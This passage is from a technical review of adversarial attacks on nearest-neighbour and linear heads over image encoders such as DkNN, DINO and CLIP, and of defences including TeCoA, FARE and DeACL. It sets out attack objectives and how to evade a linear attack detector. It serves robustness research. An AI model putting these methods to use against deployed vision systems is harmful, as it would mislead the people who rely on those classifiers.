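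Papernot and McDaniel reasoned that if a network mislabels an attacked image, some layer must have moved it from the neighbourhood of the right class to that of a wrong one. The image's neighbours in the early layers should then have different labels from those in the late layers, which would either correct the predicted label or lower its credibility.

They tested DkNN on MNIST, house numbers (SVHN) and traffic signs (GTSRB). Each cell shows the percentage accuracy under attack, first for the network alone and then for DkNN. BIM is an older form of PGD without the random start.

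| Dataset | FGSM | BIM | Carlini–Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 27.1 / 54.9 | 0.7 / 16.8 | 0.7 / 94.4 |
| SVHN | 9.3 / 28.6 | 4.7 / 17.9 | 4.7 / 80.5 |
| GTSRB | 12.3 / 22.3 | 6.5 / 13.6 | 3.0 / 74.5 |

The largest gains, which occur under the Carlini–Wagner attack, are the least informative. This attack searches for the smallest change that fools the network's own classifier, so it stops just beyond that classifier's boundary. Most of the neighbours may still belong to the right class at that point, but a slightly larger perturbation could change them.

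Papernot and McDaniel also designed an attack on DkNN itself, which altered an image to move its first-layer output towards that of the closest training image from another class. The attack succeeded on 19.6% of MNIST images at a budget of 0.3 (77/255) and on 70.0% of SVHN images at 0.1 (26/255). They argued that the successful images had become ambiguous to people too, and so were not ordinary adversarial examples.

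In *Defense Against Adversarial Images using Web-Scale Nearest-Neighbor Search*, Dubey, van der Maaten and colleagues (2019) classified each image by averaging the class probabilities that a network had given to the image's nearest neighbours among as many as 50 billion web photographs. Using one billion photographs with relevant hashtags, they achieved 46.2% accuracy on attacked ImageNet images, compared with 3.8% for the network alone. The attacker in this test did not know about the defence.

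### A smooth vote

Sitawarin and Wagner (2019), in *On the Robustness of Deep K-Nearest Neighbors*, showed that an attacker can follow a gradient after all, by replacing the hard vote with a smooth approximation. In a hard vote, a stored image counts as 1 if its distance d from the new image is below a cut-off η and as 0 otherwise. The smooth version is

v(d) = 1 / (1 + exp(α(d − η))), with α = 4

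With η = 1, reducing d from 1.10 to 1.05 leaves the hard vote unchanged but raises the smooth vote from 0.40 to 0.45. The attacker can therefore use the smooth vote to tell which pixel changes bring a stored image closer to being counted, long before the hard vote counts it.

The attack chooses 75 training images from a nearby wrong class and maximises the sum of their smooth votes over all layers. The earlier attack tried to match one image at one layer. This is harder than necessary, because the attacker only needs enough neighbours from the wrong class.

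Sitawarin and Wagner rebuilt DkNN for MNIST with the original settings and ran both attacks on it. Its clean accuracy was 98.8%. The table gives accuracy under attack, in per cent.

| Limit on the perturbation | Papernot and McDaniel's attack | Smooth-vote attack |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 (51/255) per pixel | 88.9 | 17.4 |
| Total length of about 3.4 | 50.0 | 0.6 |
| Length penalised, no fixed limit | 16.0 | 0.0 |

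With a budget of 0.3, the smooth-vote attack succeeded on all images, compared with 19.6% for the original attack. Under a per-pixel limit, it usually spread the change over the whole image without noticeably altering the digit's appearance, which weakens the argument that only ambiguous images could fool DkNN.

Credibility scores helped, but rejecting every image with a credibility below 0.1 lowered clean accuracy to 91.2%, and 28% of the attacked images at a perturbation size of 0.2 still passed. *AdvKNN* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2019) used a different substitute for the vote, a small network trained to predict the neighbours' vote shares. Its attacked digits had an average credibility of 0.46, compared with 0.10 for the smooth-vote attack, and its perturbations were slightly smaller.

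In 2020, Sitawarin and Wagner improved their attack so that it updates the chosen neighbours and the cut-off as the image changes, and also tries starting from stored images of the wrong class. The table shows the average length of the perturbation each attack needed on MNIST, so a lower number means a less robust classifier or a better attack.

| Classifier | 2019 attack | 2020 attack |
|---|---|---|
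| kNN on raw pixels, k = 5 | 3.32 | 2.19 |
| DkNN | 1.99 | 1.75 |
| kNN on the last hidden layer, k = 5 | 2.10 | 1.52 |
| Small version of Dubey and colleagues' defence | 2.01 | 1.26 |

The Carlini–Wagner attack needed perturbations with an average length of 1.40 to fool the network's ordinary classifier. Under the 2019 attack, all three feature-based defences appeared at least 40% more robust than this classifier. Under the 2020 attack, the last-layer kNN was only 9% more robust, and the version of Dubey and colleagues' defence was 10% less robust. This version used the MNIST training images rather than billions of photographs, so the result doesn't establish how robust the original defence is.

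Credibility held up better in the 2020 results. The attack needed perturbations with an average length of 4.03, which were clearly visible, to make all of DkNN's neighbours come from the same wrong class. Sitawarin and Wagner note that a better attack might overturn this result too.

### Why the missing gradient gave false reassurance

The nearest-neighbour vote has no useful gradient, but an attacker can change the features by differentiating only the network that produces them. Li and colleagues ran plain BIM against an MNIST network's own classifier, and the resulting images reduced the accuracy of a kNN head on the network's last convolutional layer from 99.0% to 2.1%. Their attack using a substitute for the vote reduced accuracy only slightly further, to 1.0%, and on Fashion-MNIST plain BIM was the stronger attack.

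The substitute mattered more for DkNN, which also uses the early layers. It lowered DkNN's MNIST accuracy from 16.8% to 6.0%. An ordinary attack on the head may leave the early layers partly intact, so a defence that uses them can look robust until someone attacks all the layers together.

This problem recurs in a later defence, *Deep Adversarially-Enhanced k-Nearest Neighbors* (Wang, Chen and Hero, 2021), which adds attacked training images to the store so that an attacked test image can find neighbours like itself. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, this raised accuracy under attack from 0.06% to 13.1%. With a network trained on attacked images, it raised accuracy from 46.7% to 50.5%. But the PGD attack targeted the network's own classifier rather than the nearest-neighbour classifier, so accuracy may be lower under an attack that targets the latter.

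Even an attack aimed at the neighbours can be too weak. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *ASK*, compared three such attacks on a CIFAR-10 network that had also been through training on attacked images. At 8/255, a kNN head on one of its later layers kept 50.8% accuracy under the 2019 smooth-vote attack and 50.5% under AdvKNN, but only 36.7% under their own attack. If s_c is the image's average similarity to its nearest stored images of class c, divided by a temperature, the ASK attack maximises

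L = −log(exp(s_y) / Σ_c exp(s_c))

This is the cross-entropy loss of an ordinary classifier with scores s_c. It uses every class, whereas the smooth-vote attack fixes one wrong class at the start.

### The number of neighbours and the distance measure

A larger k prevents one or two unusual stored images from deciding the label, but the measured gains are small. On the digits 3 and 5, the 2020 attack needed an average perturbation length of 2.75 for k = 1, 2.97 for k = 3 and 3.09 for k = 5. The exact minimum for k = 1 is 2.48, so the attack overshoots by about 11%. It may overshoot by more at larger k, which could explain part of the apparent gain. Under the ASK attack, increasing k from 5 to 10 raised accuracy from 36.7% to 38.6%. Dubey and colleagues found no further benefit beyond k = 50.

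Theory suggests that k would have to be very large to give useful protection. Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri (2017), in *Analyzing the Robustness of Nearest Neighbors to Adversarial Examples*, studied two-class problems in which both labels can occur at the same point. They proved that for any fixed k, the smallest perturbation that changes the predicted label at such points shrinks towards zero as the store grows. This is because a large enough store will, by chance, contain k images of the less common class close together and very near almost any such point.

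They also proved that kNN becomes as robust as the best possible classifier if k grows at least as fast as √(dn log n), where d is the number of dimensions and n the number of stored images. For ImageNet's 1.28 million images and features of 1,024 numbers, this expression is about 136,000, before multiplying by an unknown constant. ImageNet has only about 1,300 images per class, so with k that large, nearly all the votes would come from other classes. A smaller k might be enough, since they didn't prove that k must grow this fast.

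The distance measure seems to matter little. With Euclidean distance instead of cosine similarity, accuracy under the ASK attack was 1.7 to 2.9 points lower, depending on the layers used. The paper doesn't give clean accuracy for each measure, so the gap may have existed before the attack.

### The stored images

In Dubey and colleagues' tests, each doubling of the store's size raised accuracy under attack by a roughly constant number of percentage points. At equal size, a store of photographs with relevant hashtags gave accuracy 1 to 4 points higher than a store of random ones. Switching from ImageNet's training images to a billion tagged photographs added 17.6 points under attack and 21.0 points on clean images, so much of the benefit came from a better classifier rather than greater resistance to attack.

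This is consistent with the theorem about growing stores, because the theorem concerns the smallest change an attacker with full knowledge could make, and these attackers ignored the store. When Dubey and colleagues let the attacker search the same billion photographs and push the image away from its 50 nearest neighbours, the defence gave only limited protection. It remained effective if the attacker's collection shared few images with the defender's.

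Keeping the stored images secret probably gives less protection when the encoder is public. The feature attack of Inkawhich and colleagues reduced kNN accuracy on DINOv2 to a few per cent without using any stored images.

Mislabelled images make the overlap between classes worse. Suppose 1% of the labels in an evenly spread store are wrong. If the features vary in only two dimensions, the nearest mislabelled image is typically about ten times as far away as the nearest stored image. In 20 dimensions it is only about 1.26 times as far (the ratio is 100 to the power 1/D for D dimensions). With k = 1, a short displacement could then reach a wrong label. An isolated stored image can also cause errors, because it determines the 1-NN label of every feature that lands in the empty region around it.

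Wang and colleagues proposed cleaning the store by removing images until no two with different labels lie within a chosen distance. Their method first keeps images whose labels clearly match those around them, then removes as few of the others as possible. On three datasets, 1-NN with the cleaned store resisted attack at least as well as ordinary 1-NN. The method covers only two classes and k = 1.

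Disagreement among a clean image's nearest neighbours is a useful warning that the image may be vulnerable to attack. In the ASK experiments, all 50 neighbours agreed for 86.9% of the images that withstood the attack, but for only 22.9% of those that did not. A user could check for agreement before any attack, without computing gradients.

### Which layer supplies the features

Dubey and colleagues found that kNN on earlier layers was less accurate on clean images but lost less accuracy as the perturbation grew. On CIFAR-10, Wang, Chen and Hero likewise saw clean accuracy rise and accuracy under attack fall sharply from one block of layers to the next.

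On MNIST, at a perturbation size of 0.2, the 2019 smooth-vote attack left kNN on raw pixels with 85.1% accuracy and DkNN, which searches a network's features, with 17.4%. The neighbour vote was therefore not the main weakness in these systems. In pixel space, the image moves only by the perturbation itself, but a network can turn the same perturbation into a much larger movement relative to the distances between classes.

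An attack is somewhat weaker when the attacker doesn't know which layer the kNN classifier uses. In the ASK tests, attacking an earlier layer left the later layer's kNN accuracy at 55.2%, compared with 36.7% for a direct attack. Attacking both layers together reduced it to 37.1%, so an attacker can easily get around not knowing the layer.

### From small networks to DINOv2 and CLIP

Most of these experiments used small networks trained with labels on the task itself, and the MNIST perturbation budgets are many times larger than those common for photographs. The percentages therefore don't carry over to foundation models, but the method still applies because a smooth vote only requires an encoder through which the attacker can compute gradients.

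Users of DINOv2 or CLIP normally store only the final feature, so they lack whatever protection DkNN gained from early layers. The closest comparison to their setup is kNN on a last hidden layer, which plain attacks on the classification head already defeated. The weighted vote common in evaluations of these encoders is even easier to attack. Its weights change smoothly as long as the set of neighbours stays the same, so the attacker can differentiate them directly.

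Few published attacks seem to target the neighbours of foundation-model features. The closest recent example is the attack on DINOv2-based defect detectors in *Adversarially Robust Few-Shot Anomaly Detection with Vision Foundation Models*. The attack targets the distance from each patch of a product photograph to the nearest patch in the stored photographs of flawless products.

This distance has a gradient almost everywhere, but the paper describes the gradient as too noisy for a standard attack because the nearest patch keeps changing. The attacker instead trains a three-layer network that takes a feature and predicts its distance, then uses PGD to raise the predicted distance for normal patches and lower it for defective ones. On the MVTec-AD benchmark, with a perturbation budget of 8/255 and four stored photographs, the AUROC for separating defective from normal products fell from 97.5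 to 25.8, which means the detector under attack usually ranked normal products as more suspicious than defective ones.

Storing eight photographs instead of one raised the AUROC under attack only from 20.8 to 23.5. With four photographs, a defence that shifts the image by a few pixels and corrects its features raised the AUROC to 76.2, but an attack designed to get through that defence lowered it to 67.1.

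No published study seems to have tested a smooth-vote or ASK attack on a kNN classifier that uses CLIP or DINOv2 features. At 16/255, such an attack could hardly lower accuracy much further, because a feature attack already reduces it to almost zero. A test would be more informative at budgets below 1/255, where the choice of direction matters more, and for measuring the effect on confidence. An attacker who moves a feature into a dense group of wrong-class images might get a unanimous vote, and a threshold on the vote share would then accept the wrong label.

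## What happens to attacked images in feature space

An attacked image's features may end up among those of a wrong class, in an empty region, or still close to those of its own class. Each outcome affects the heads differently. Researchers have tried to see which one occurs by reducing the features from hundreds or thousands of dimensions to two-dimensional maps. Two of these maps seem to contradict each other.

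### Two maps of attacked features

Inkawhich and colleagues ran their feature attack on LAION's ViT-H/14, using photographs from 20 ImageNet classes. They mapped the CLIP features from that encoder and from OpenAI's ViT-L/14 with t-SNE, which arranges points on a plane so that close neighbours stay close. At 4/255, the attacked images were still mixed in with the clean ones. They separated completely at 8/255 on ViT-H/14 and at 16/255 on ViT-L/14. At those strengths, the attacked images formed a single cluster, almost indistinguishable from photographs of unrelated subjects and possibly no longer separable by class.

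In *Exploring Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Vision Transformers trained with DINO*, Rando, Naimi and colleagues (2022) used UMAP, which also tries to keep neighbours together. They ran a head attack on the ViT-S/16 version of DINO at a budget of 0.03, or about 7.7/255, which reduced ImageNet accuracy from 76.8% to zero. On their map, the attacked images still lay close to clean images of their true class. They were separable from the clean images, though, even within a class.

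DINO's training method doesn't seem to make its features unusually fragile. At a budget of 0.001, PGD left DINO's ViT-B/16 with 56.8% accuracy and a ViT-B/16 trained on labels with 47.7%. At 0.03, neither model's accuracy exceeded 0.7%.

### Why the maps differ

The two experiments differ in almost every respect.

| | Inkawhich and colleagues | Rando and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder | CLIP ViT-H/14 and ViT-L/14 | DINO ViT-S/16 |
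| Attack | feature attack | head attack |
| Budget | several, including 4, 8 and 16/255 | about 7.7/255 |
| Feature | the encoder's final output | class tokens of the last four layers, joined |
| Map | t-SNE | UMAP with Canberra distance |

The perturbation budget can't fully explain the difference between the CLIP and DINO results. It matters within one attack, since the CLIP images separated only as the budget grew. But on the attacked encoder they had already separated at 8/255, almost exactly the budget of the DINO experiment.

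The attacker's objective is a more likely cause. Only displacement that changes the class scores helps a head attack succeed, and a tiny displacement is enough if the head gives large weights to directions in which clean features vary little.

A made-up example with two-dimensional features shows how this could produce the DINO map. Clean images lie at (3, 0.1) for class A and (−3, −0.1) for class B. A linear head chooses A if x₁ + 40x₂ is above zero, so a clean A image scores 7. An attack that changes only x₂, from 0.1 to −0.2, lowers the score to −5 and changes the label to B. The feature moves only 0.3 and is still about 6 away from the B images. On a map, the attacked A images would lie beside the clean ones, separable from them but with the wrong label.

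Joining four layers could also keep attacked images near their class, if the attack changes the last layer more than the earlier ones. Islam, Chacko and colleagues found this pattern in a 12-layer ViT-B trained on labels (*Mechanistic Understandings of Representation Vulnerabilities and Engineering Robust Vision Transformers*, 2025). They pulled each image's class token towards the token of an image from another class, then compared the clean and attacked tokens at every layer for 500 images. The tokens stayed similar in the first three layers, drifted apart in the next six, and diverged sharply in the last three.

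If the four tokens have equal lengths, the cosine between two joined features is the average of the four layers' cosines. For example, cosines of 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0 average 0.5, so the joined features would look fairly similar even though the final tokens were at right angles. Nobody has reported the layer-by-layer cosines for DINO under the attack of Rando and colleagues, so the size of this effect is unknown.

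The Canberra distance may matter as well. It is defined as

d(a, b) = Σᵢ |aᵢ − bᵢ| / (|aᵢ| + |bᵢ|)

so each entry contributes at most 1, however far it moves. A change from 10 to 12 adds only 0.09, whereas a change from 0.01 to −0.01 adds the full 1. An attack that greatly changed a few large entries would hardly affect this distance, but it could change the cosine or Euclidean distance a great deal. Two images that are neighbours on the DINO map may therefore not be neighbours for an ordinary kNN classifier.

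### What each map predicts for kNN and a linear probe

If attacked images form a detached cluster, as on the CLIP map, kNN and a linear probe should both fail. Many attacked images would have the same few stored images as nearest neighbours, drawn from whichever classes are closest to the cluster. They would also fall on the same side of most of the probe's boundaries. Both classifiers would then assign most of the images to a few classes. A classifier that gave every attacked image the same label would score 5% on 20 equally common classes.

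The linear probe and the nearest-neighbour classifier could still differ in confidence, because the shared neighbours might have the same wrong label while the probe scored no class much higher than the others. This fits the Oxford Pets comparison, where a feature attack lowered the probe's confidence more reliably than it lowered the nearest-neighbour vote share.

However, if attacked images stay closest to clean images of their own class, as the DINO map suggests, kNN should label them correctly while the linear probe fails. In the invented example, the nearest stored image is 0.3 away and belongs to the right class.

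Rando and colleagues did not report kNN accuracy, which would have tested this prediction directly. Older evidence is against it, because Li and colleagues' attack on a small digit network's own classifier also defeated kNN on the network's features. The map also differs from a real kNN head, which normally stores only clean images. The map includes attacked images, so an attacked image's closest neighbours there may be other attacked images from the same class.

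### What two-dimensional maps distort

t-SNE converts the distances from each point into neighbour probabilities, then looks for positions on the plane that give similar probabilities. Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025), in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*, showed that this procedure discards information about how well separated the clusters are. Adding the same constant to every squared distance leaves the map unchanged.

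Suppose the squared distance is 1 between points in the same cluster and 9 between points in different clusters, so points in different clusters are three times as far apart. Adding 100 to both squared distances gives 101 and 109. The distances are now 10.05 and 10.44, a difference of only 4%, but t-SNE can produce exactly the same map as before. The wide gap around the attacked CLIP images therefore doesn't measure how far the attack moved them.

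t-SNE maps can also hide outliers. Bergam and colleagues proved that, for large datasets, t-SNE cannot place a point further from the other points than about 3.3 times the width of that group. In practice, the gap was seldom more than 0.2 times the width. When they mapped the financial records of 5,050 users, t-SNE mixed the 50 fraudulent users in with everyone else, although they lay outside the main group in the original data. If UMAP treats outliers similarly, attacked DINO images could appear beside their true class even after their features have moved far from it.

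Researchers disagree about how much these distortions matter. Chari and Pachter (2023), in *The specious art of single-cell genomics*, argued that two-dimensional maps distort biological data so badly that they hinder exploration. Lause, Berens and Kobak (2024), in *The art of seeing the elephant in the room*, replied that the maps preserve classes better than distances. On three cell datasets, fewer than 40% of a cell's neighbours in the original data were also its neighbours on the map, yet a kNN vote on the map identified the cell type with more than 90% accuracy.

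Lause and colleagues recommend using maps to form hypotheses and then testing them on the original data. Inkawhich and colleagues would need such a test to establish that the attacked images on their map really form one cluster. Rando and colleagues did test one of their hypotheses, that clean and attacked images are separable.

### Detecting attacked images with a linear layer

For this test, Rando and colleagues sorted 311 ImageNet classes into nine groups of animals, such as dogs, birds and insects. A linear head on the frozen DINO encoder reached 97.3% accuracy on the 3,600 clean test images. They then trained a second linear layer to classify features as coming from clean or attacked images. The table gives this second layer's accuracy in per cent; guessing would score 50.

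| PGD budget in training | PGD, 0.001 | PGD, 0.03 | PGD, 0.1 | Carlini–Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 58.2 | 73.4 | 74.9 | 72.5 |
| 0.03 | 50.2 | 99.5 | 99.6 | 56.5 |
| 0.1 | 50.0 | 81.4 | 99.9 | 50.3 |

A detector trained on attacks of strength 0.03 recognised attacks of that strength almost perfectly. It missed attacks of strength 0.001, but these did little harm, leaving the original head with 89.2% accuracy. It also did little better than guessing on the Carlini–Wagner attack, which is a more serious failure because that attack reduced the head's accuracy to 0.1%.

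A linear detector can succeed only if attacked images score higher than clean ones along a single direction in feature space, whatever their class. The invented example has no such direction. Its clean images lie at (3, 0.1) and (−3, −0.1), and its attacked images at (3, −0.2) and (−3, 0.2). Both pairs have their midpoint at (0, 0), so no straight line can separate the pairs. Real attacks must therefore add a shift that images of all nine groups share.

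### Whether class information survives

Rando and colleagues also trained a new linear head on attacked images with their correct labels. At 0.03, it labelled 99.86% of attacked images correctly but only 0.61% of clean ones. The original head scored 97.5% on clean images and 0% on attacked ones. Random guessing among nine groups would score 11%, so each head was systematically wrong on the type of image it had not been trained on.

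The accuracy on attacked images is suspiciously high, because it exceeds the original head's accuracy on clean images. The attack used each image's correct label to set the direction in which it pushed the feature. That direction can therefore reveal the label, and a head trained on attacked images can learn to predict the label from it.

The invented example reproduces this pattern. A new head that chooses A if x₁ − 40x₂ is above zero gives attacked A images a score of 11 and attacked B images a score of −11, so it labels both correctly. It gives clean A images a score of −1 and mislabels them. Its success on attacked images comes mostly from x₂, the entry that the attacker changed. The original class information in x₁ also survives, and a head that used only x₁ would label clean and attacked images correctly. But the new head's high accuracy on attacked images wouldn't be enough to prove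 that this information had survived.

An attack towards a randomly chosen wrong class would be a better test, since how it moves the features would depend mostly on that class rather than the correct one. A feature attack would not use the label in its objective, but the attacked features could still indicate the class. For example, if the attack reversed each feature, the features would still be grouped by class, so a head with reversed weights could recover the labels even though the original head and kNN would fail.

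### Training only the head to resist attacks

These results suggested two defences that leave the encoder frozen. One uses the detector to send each image to either the original head or the head trained on attacked images. The other trains a single head on a mixture of clean images and images attacked using a fixed copy of the classifier. Both defences in the table were trained on PGD attacks at 0.03, and the figures are accuracy in per cent.

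| Defence | Clean | PGD, 0.03 | Carlini–Wagner | PGD from DINO ViT-B/16, 0.03 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.3 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 7.7 |
| Detector and two heads | 96.9 | 99.5 | 5.7 | 43.3 |
| One head, mixed training | 93.3 | 98.7 | 86.6 | 66.0 |

Mixed training did best overall, raising average accuracy over eight attacks, including these three, from 24.0% to 87.3%. The mixed head was also more accurate on PGD images than on clean ones, so it too may have learned to use the attack's shift in the features as a cue to the class. Its lower accuracy on perturbations from the larger DINO encoder fits this explanation, because those perturbations may shift the features differently.

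None of the attacks in the table took the new heads into account. Rando and colleagues left such adaptive attacks to future work. The detector looks easy to evade, because it measures only one direction in a space of 1,536 dimensions. An attacker could maximise

classification error − λ × detector score

and so favour perturbations that change the label without moving the feature in the detector's direction. Against the two-headed defence, the attacker would only need to fool the original head while keeping the detector's score low.

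Rando and colleagues ran one experiment in which the attacker adapted. They kept the encoder frozen and trained the head adversarially, computing new attacks on its current weights at each step. A linear head did not generalise well, so they used a network with three hidden layers. Training worked for very small perturbation budgets, but accuracy collapsed as the budget grew.

They mapped the features at 0.03 to find out why. The new attacks had moved images of different classes into a region where the head could no longer tell them apart. This map resembles the CLIP map more than their first one, although they used the same encoder, budget and mapping method as in the first. Changing the head under attack may have been enough to change the map. The experiment also suggests the mixed head's 98.7% accuracy depended heavily on the attacks being aimed at a different head.

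### A shift that attacks have in common

A shared direction like the one the linear detector found in DINO's features also appears in CLIP's, even when the attacks target other models. In *A Classifier-Agnostic Zero-Shot Adversarial Attack Detection via CLIP*, Krakover, Levi and colleagues (2026) attacked four ordinary image classifiers and then passed the images through CLIP. The average CLIP feature of the attacked images moved away from that of the clean ones, and moved further as the perturbation budget grew.

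CLIP's text encoder gives some idea of what this shift represents. Krakover and colleagues compared each image with ten prompts, including "An image with unnatural texture" and "An image with corrupted pixels", and combined the ten cosine similarities into one score. They chose the prompts by hand on validation images but set the weights with only 200 clean images. For attacks at 8/255 on DeiT-Small, a vision transformer, the score separated PGD images from clean ones with an AUROC of 98.2. Wording mattered, as the prompt "A noisy image" hardly separated the attacked images from the clean ones.

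Detection was weaker for Carlini–Wagner (AUROC 77.3) and DeepFool (78.6), two attacks that search for small perturbations. Krakover and colleagues found that these perturbations tend to follow the edges in the image, whereas PGD perturbations look more like noise. Rando and colleagues' detector had the same weakness on DINO. Part of the shared shift is therefore probably a response to the texture that some attacks add, rather than a change necessary to cause an error.

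Nie and colleagues found that Gaussian noise with a budget of 4/255 barely changed CLIP features. But a detector can use a small shift if the same shift occurs in almost every image. Krakover and colleagues did not test attackers who were trying to avoid CLIP, so their results do not show whether such an attacker could suppress the shift.

### What text descriptions and concept probes show

Inkawhich and colleagues also used CLIP-Interrogator, a tool that looks for a text prompt whose CLIP feature matches an image's. They compared the prompts for several photographs before and after their attack. A few prompts changed subject completely, from a salamander to a painting of a cat, and from a train to luggage.

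Most descriptions kept roughly the same subject but mentioned a different style or texture. The prompts for a hamburger and for pizzas now included fractals, a sailboat was described as a painting, and a salad as "glitchy". Others became vaguer, calling a hamburger a sandwich and a strawberry cake a plate of food on a table. These are examples without counts of how often each change occurred, but the references to texture agree with the prompts that worked for Krakover and colleagues.

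Vaguer descriptions need not cause errors. If a zero-shot classifier has "hamburger" in its list but not "sandwich", a hamburger image that has moved towards "sandwich" may still be closest to the "hamburger" prompt. Its confidence could fall, however, and Inkawhich and colleagues point out that a threshold low enough to accept the attacked hamburger might also accept sandwiches that are not hamburgers.

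*Adversarial Robustification via Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2024) gives a similar example for an attack on a volleyball photograph. It ranks short descriptions of visual concepts by their CLIP similarity to the image. After the attack, the top-ranked concepts shifted from volleyball towards minor details, such as a long horizontal bar, rather than to random concepts or a different object.

Text descriptions cover only the encoder's final output, but concept probes can also be applied to its earlier layers. A concept probe is a linear classifier that detects a simple property, such as a colour or shape, from one layer's activations. In a preliminary experiment on CLIP, an attack made a classifier label a lemon as a tomato. In the last layer, the probe for the lemon's oval shape gradually stopped responding and the sphere probe began to respond. The sphere probe's response hardly changed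 in the first layer or halfway through the encoder.

When the target was a banana instead, the yellow probe's output stayed the same throughout, since lemons and bananas are both yellow. The attack apparently changed the properties that distinguished the two classes and left a shared one alone. This is expected of a head attack, because changing features that don't affect the score doesn't help it succeed. The late changes also agree with the layer measurements of Islam and colleagues. However, the experiment covers only a few fruits, and the probes may have learned something other than the intended concepts.

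### Whether the size of the displacement predicts lost accuracy

Ordinary image edits provide a useful comparison, because nobody chooses them to cross a decision boundary. *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations* measures how far nine such edits move the features of CLIP and DINOv2. Its main measure, DivergenceRadius, works as follows:

1. Apply one kind of edit to an image at several strengths.
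2. Compute the features of the edited images and scale each to length one.
3. Find the smallest ball that contains all of these features. Its radius is the DivergenceRadius.

DivergenceRadius ranges from 0, when the edit never changes the feature, to 1. It measures the spread of a whole set of features, which the distance between the two furthest apart may not capture. For example, three features spaced 120° apart on a circle have a DivergenceRadius of 1, but the paper's cosine measure, (1 − the lowest cosine)/2, is only 0.75.

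The table shows how many percentage points six of the edits take off ImageNet accuracy. The zero-shot results are for CLIP ViT-L/14 and the linear-probe results are for the largest DINOv2 encoder, so the columns aren't a fair comparison of the two heads.

| Edit | CLIP, zero-shot | DINOv2, linear probe |
|---|---|---|
| Contrast | 1.1 | 0.2 |
| Gaussian noise | 2.4 | 0.9 |
| JPEG compression | 3.3 | 2.0 |
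| Frost | 7.0 | 3.0 |
| Defocus blur | 8.3 | 4.4 |
| Glass blur | 9.4 | 3.7 |

Edits that spread the features further usually reduce accuracy more. Across the nine edits, the correlation between average DivergenceRadius and lost accuracy was 0.92 for zero-shot classification and 0.89 for the linear probe. On Food-101, the correlations were 0.94 and 0.93. The cosine measure did almost as well. DivergenceRadius didn't rank the edits perfectly, since defocus blur gave CLIP the largest radius but glass blur reduced its accuracy more.

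Size is a good predictor here, probably because the edits have no particular relation to the class boundaries. Only some displacements point towards a boundary, but averaged over thousands of images, longer ones cross more boundaries. An attacker chooses the direction deliberately, so size is no longer a reliable predictor. In Pulfer and colleagues' tests on DINOv2, for instance, the attack that rotated the class token less caused more errors.

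The edits also lowered accuracy by at most 12.7 points (on Food-101), whereas attacks often remove almost all of it. Predicting an attack's effect from a line fitted to the edits would therefore mean extrapolating far beyond the data. A longer displacement also can't lower accuracy much further once it is close to zero. The study leaves adversarial perturbations to future work.

Even for ordinary edits, a small displacement doesn't guarantee accurate classification. The study fine-tuned CLIP to keep an image's feature stable under JPEG compression, normally with a second loss term that kept the new features close to the original ones. With both terms weighted equally, the average DivergenceRadius was 0.06 and zero-shot accuracy was 67.99%, almost unchanged. Without the second term, the radius fell to 0.01 and accuracy to 0.16%. The features had probably become too alike to classify, a risk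 that Mousavi and colleagues guarded against in speech encoders.

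## Encoders trained to resist attack, and which classifiers they protect

Adversarial fine-tuning changes the encoder's weights. In each training step, PGD finds a damaging perturbation for each image, and the optimiser then adjusts the weights to reduce its effect. Unlike a test-time defence, adversarial fine-tuning adds no computation when the system classifies an image.

Published methods differ in what they try to keep unchanged under attack. TeCoA keeps the labels that a fixed list of prompts produces, FARE keeps CLIP's original feature, and DeACL keeps the direction of a self-supervised encoder's feature. This choice affects which classifiers the new encoder protects and whether classifiers built on the original encoder still work with the new one.

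### TeCoA, FARE and DeACL

In the formulas below, f is the original encoder, f′ is the copy under training, and g is CLIP's text encoder, which stays fixed.

Mao and colleagues introduced TeCoA (text-guided contrastive adversarial training) in 2023. It needs labelled images and one prompt tⱼ per class. With cⱼ = cos(f′(x + δ), g(tⱼ)), it minimises

L_TeCoA = max over δ of −log( exp(c_y) / Σⱼ exp(cⱼ) )

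This method adversarially trains a zero-shot classifier, usually with prompts for ImageNet's 1,000 classes. The survey *Navigating the Trade-off* (2025) explains that the training includes text because standard adversarial training breaks the match between images and captions that CLIP's zero-shot ability depends on.

FARE (fine-tuning for adversarially robust embeddings), from Schlarmann and colleagues, uses neither labels nor text. It minimises

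L_FARE = max over δ of ‖f′(x + δ) − f(x)‖²

If this distance is small for the worst perturbation, it is also small for δ = 0, so the new encoder's feature for the clean image stays close to the original encoder's.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Decoupled Adversarial Contrastive Learning for Self-supervised Adversarial Robustness*, introduced DeACL. They first train an ordinary encoder without labels, then train a robust copy of it. With d(a, b) = 1 − cos(a, b), the copy minimises

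L_DeACL = d(f′(x), f(x)) + 2 d(f′(x + δ), f′(x))

Here δ is the perturbation that turns f′(x + δ) furthest from f(x). One term keeps the clean feature pointing in its original direction, and the other keeps the attacked feature close to the clean one. Zhang and colleagues also tried pulling the attacked feature directly towards f(x), much as FARE does, but this worked less well.

### What the losses imply for old and new heads

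FARE's loss penalises the distance between an attacked image's feature and the original feature f(x), and the safe radii of linear probes and kNN heads are measured from that same point. Suppose an old linear probe has a safe radius of 3 around f(x). If the new encoder keeps every attacked version of the image within 2 of f(x), the probe still gives the same label. The same holds for an old kNN store, where the safe radius is the half-gap between neighbours. FARE should therefore protect existing heads without retraining them, provided it keeps the distance below their safe radii.

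TeCoA offers no such assurance. It constrains only the cosines between features and the training prompts, so features can move in ways that affect other classes. Schlarmann and colleagues also point out that the loss ignores feature length. Training could multiply each image's feature by a different factor without changing the loss, which might disrupt a probe with biases or a kNN classifier that uses Euclidean distance.

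DeACL ignores length as well, but it does preserve the original direction.

| Head | TeCoA on CLIP | FARE on CLIP | DeACL on DINO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts for the training classes | most direct protection | should keep working | no text encoder |
| Prompts for other classes | may lose accuracy | should keep working | no text encoder |
| Old linear probe | probably needs retraining | should keep working | depends on feature lengths |
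| Old kNN store | probably needs rebuilding | should keep working | should work with cosine similarity |
| New probe or store | may work well | may work well | may work well |

Schlarmann and colleagues measured how far the new CLIP encoders' features had moved from the original encoder's on 500 ImageNet photographs. The table gives the mean squared distance from the original encoder's feature for the clean image. The budget beside each name is the one used in training.

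| Encoder | Clean image | Attacked image, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 0 | 903.8 |
| TeCoA, 2/255 | 236.9 | 301.9 |
| FARE, 2/255 | 32.7 | 103.9 |
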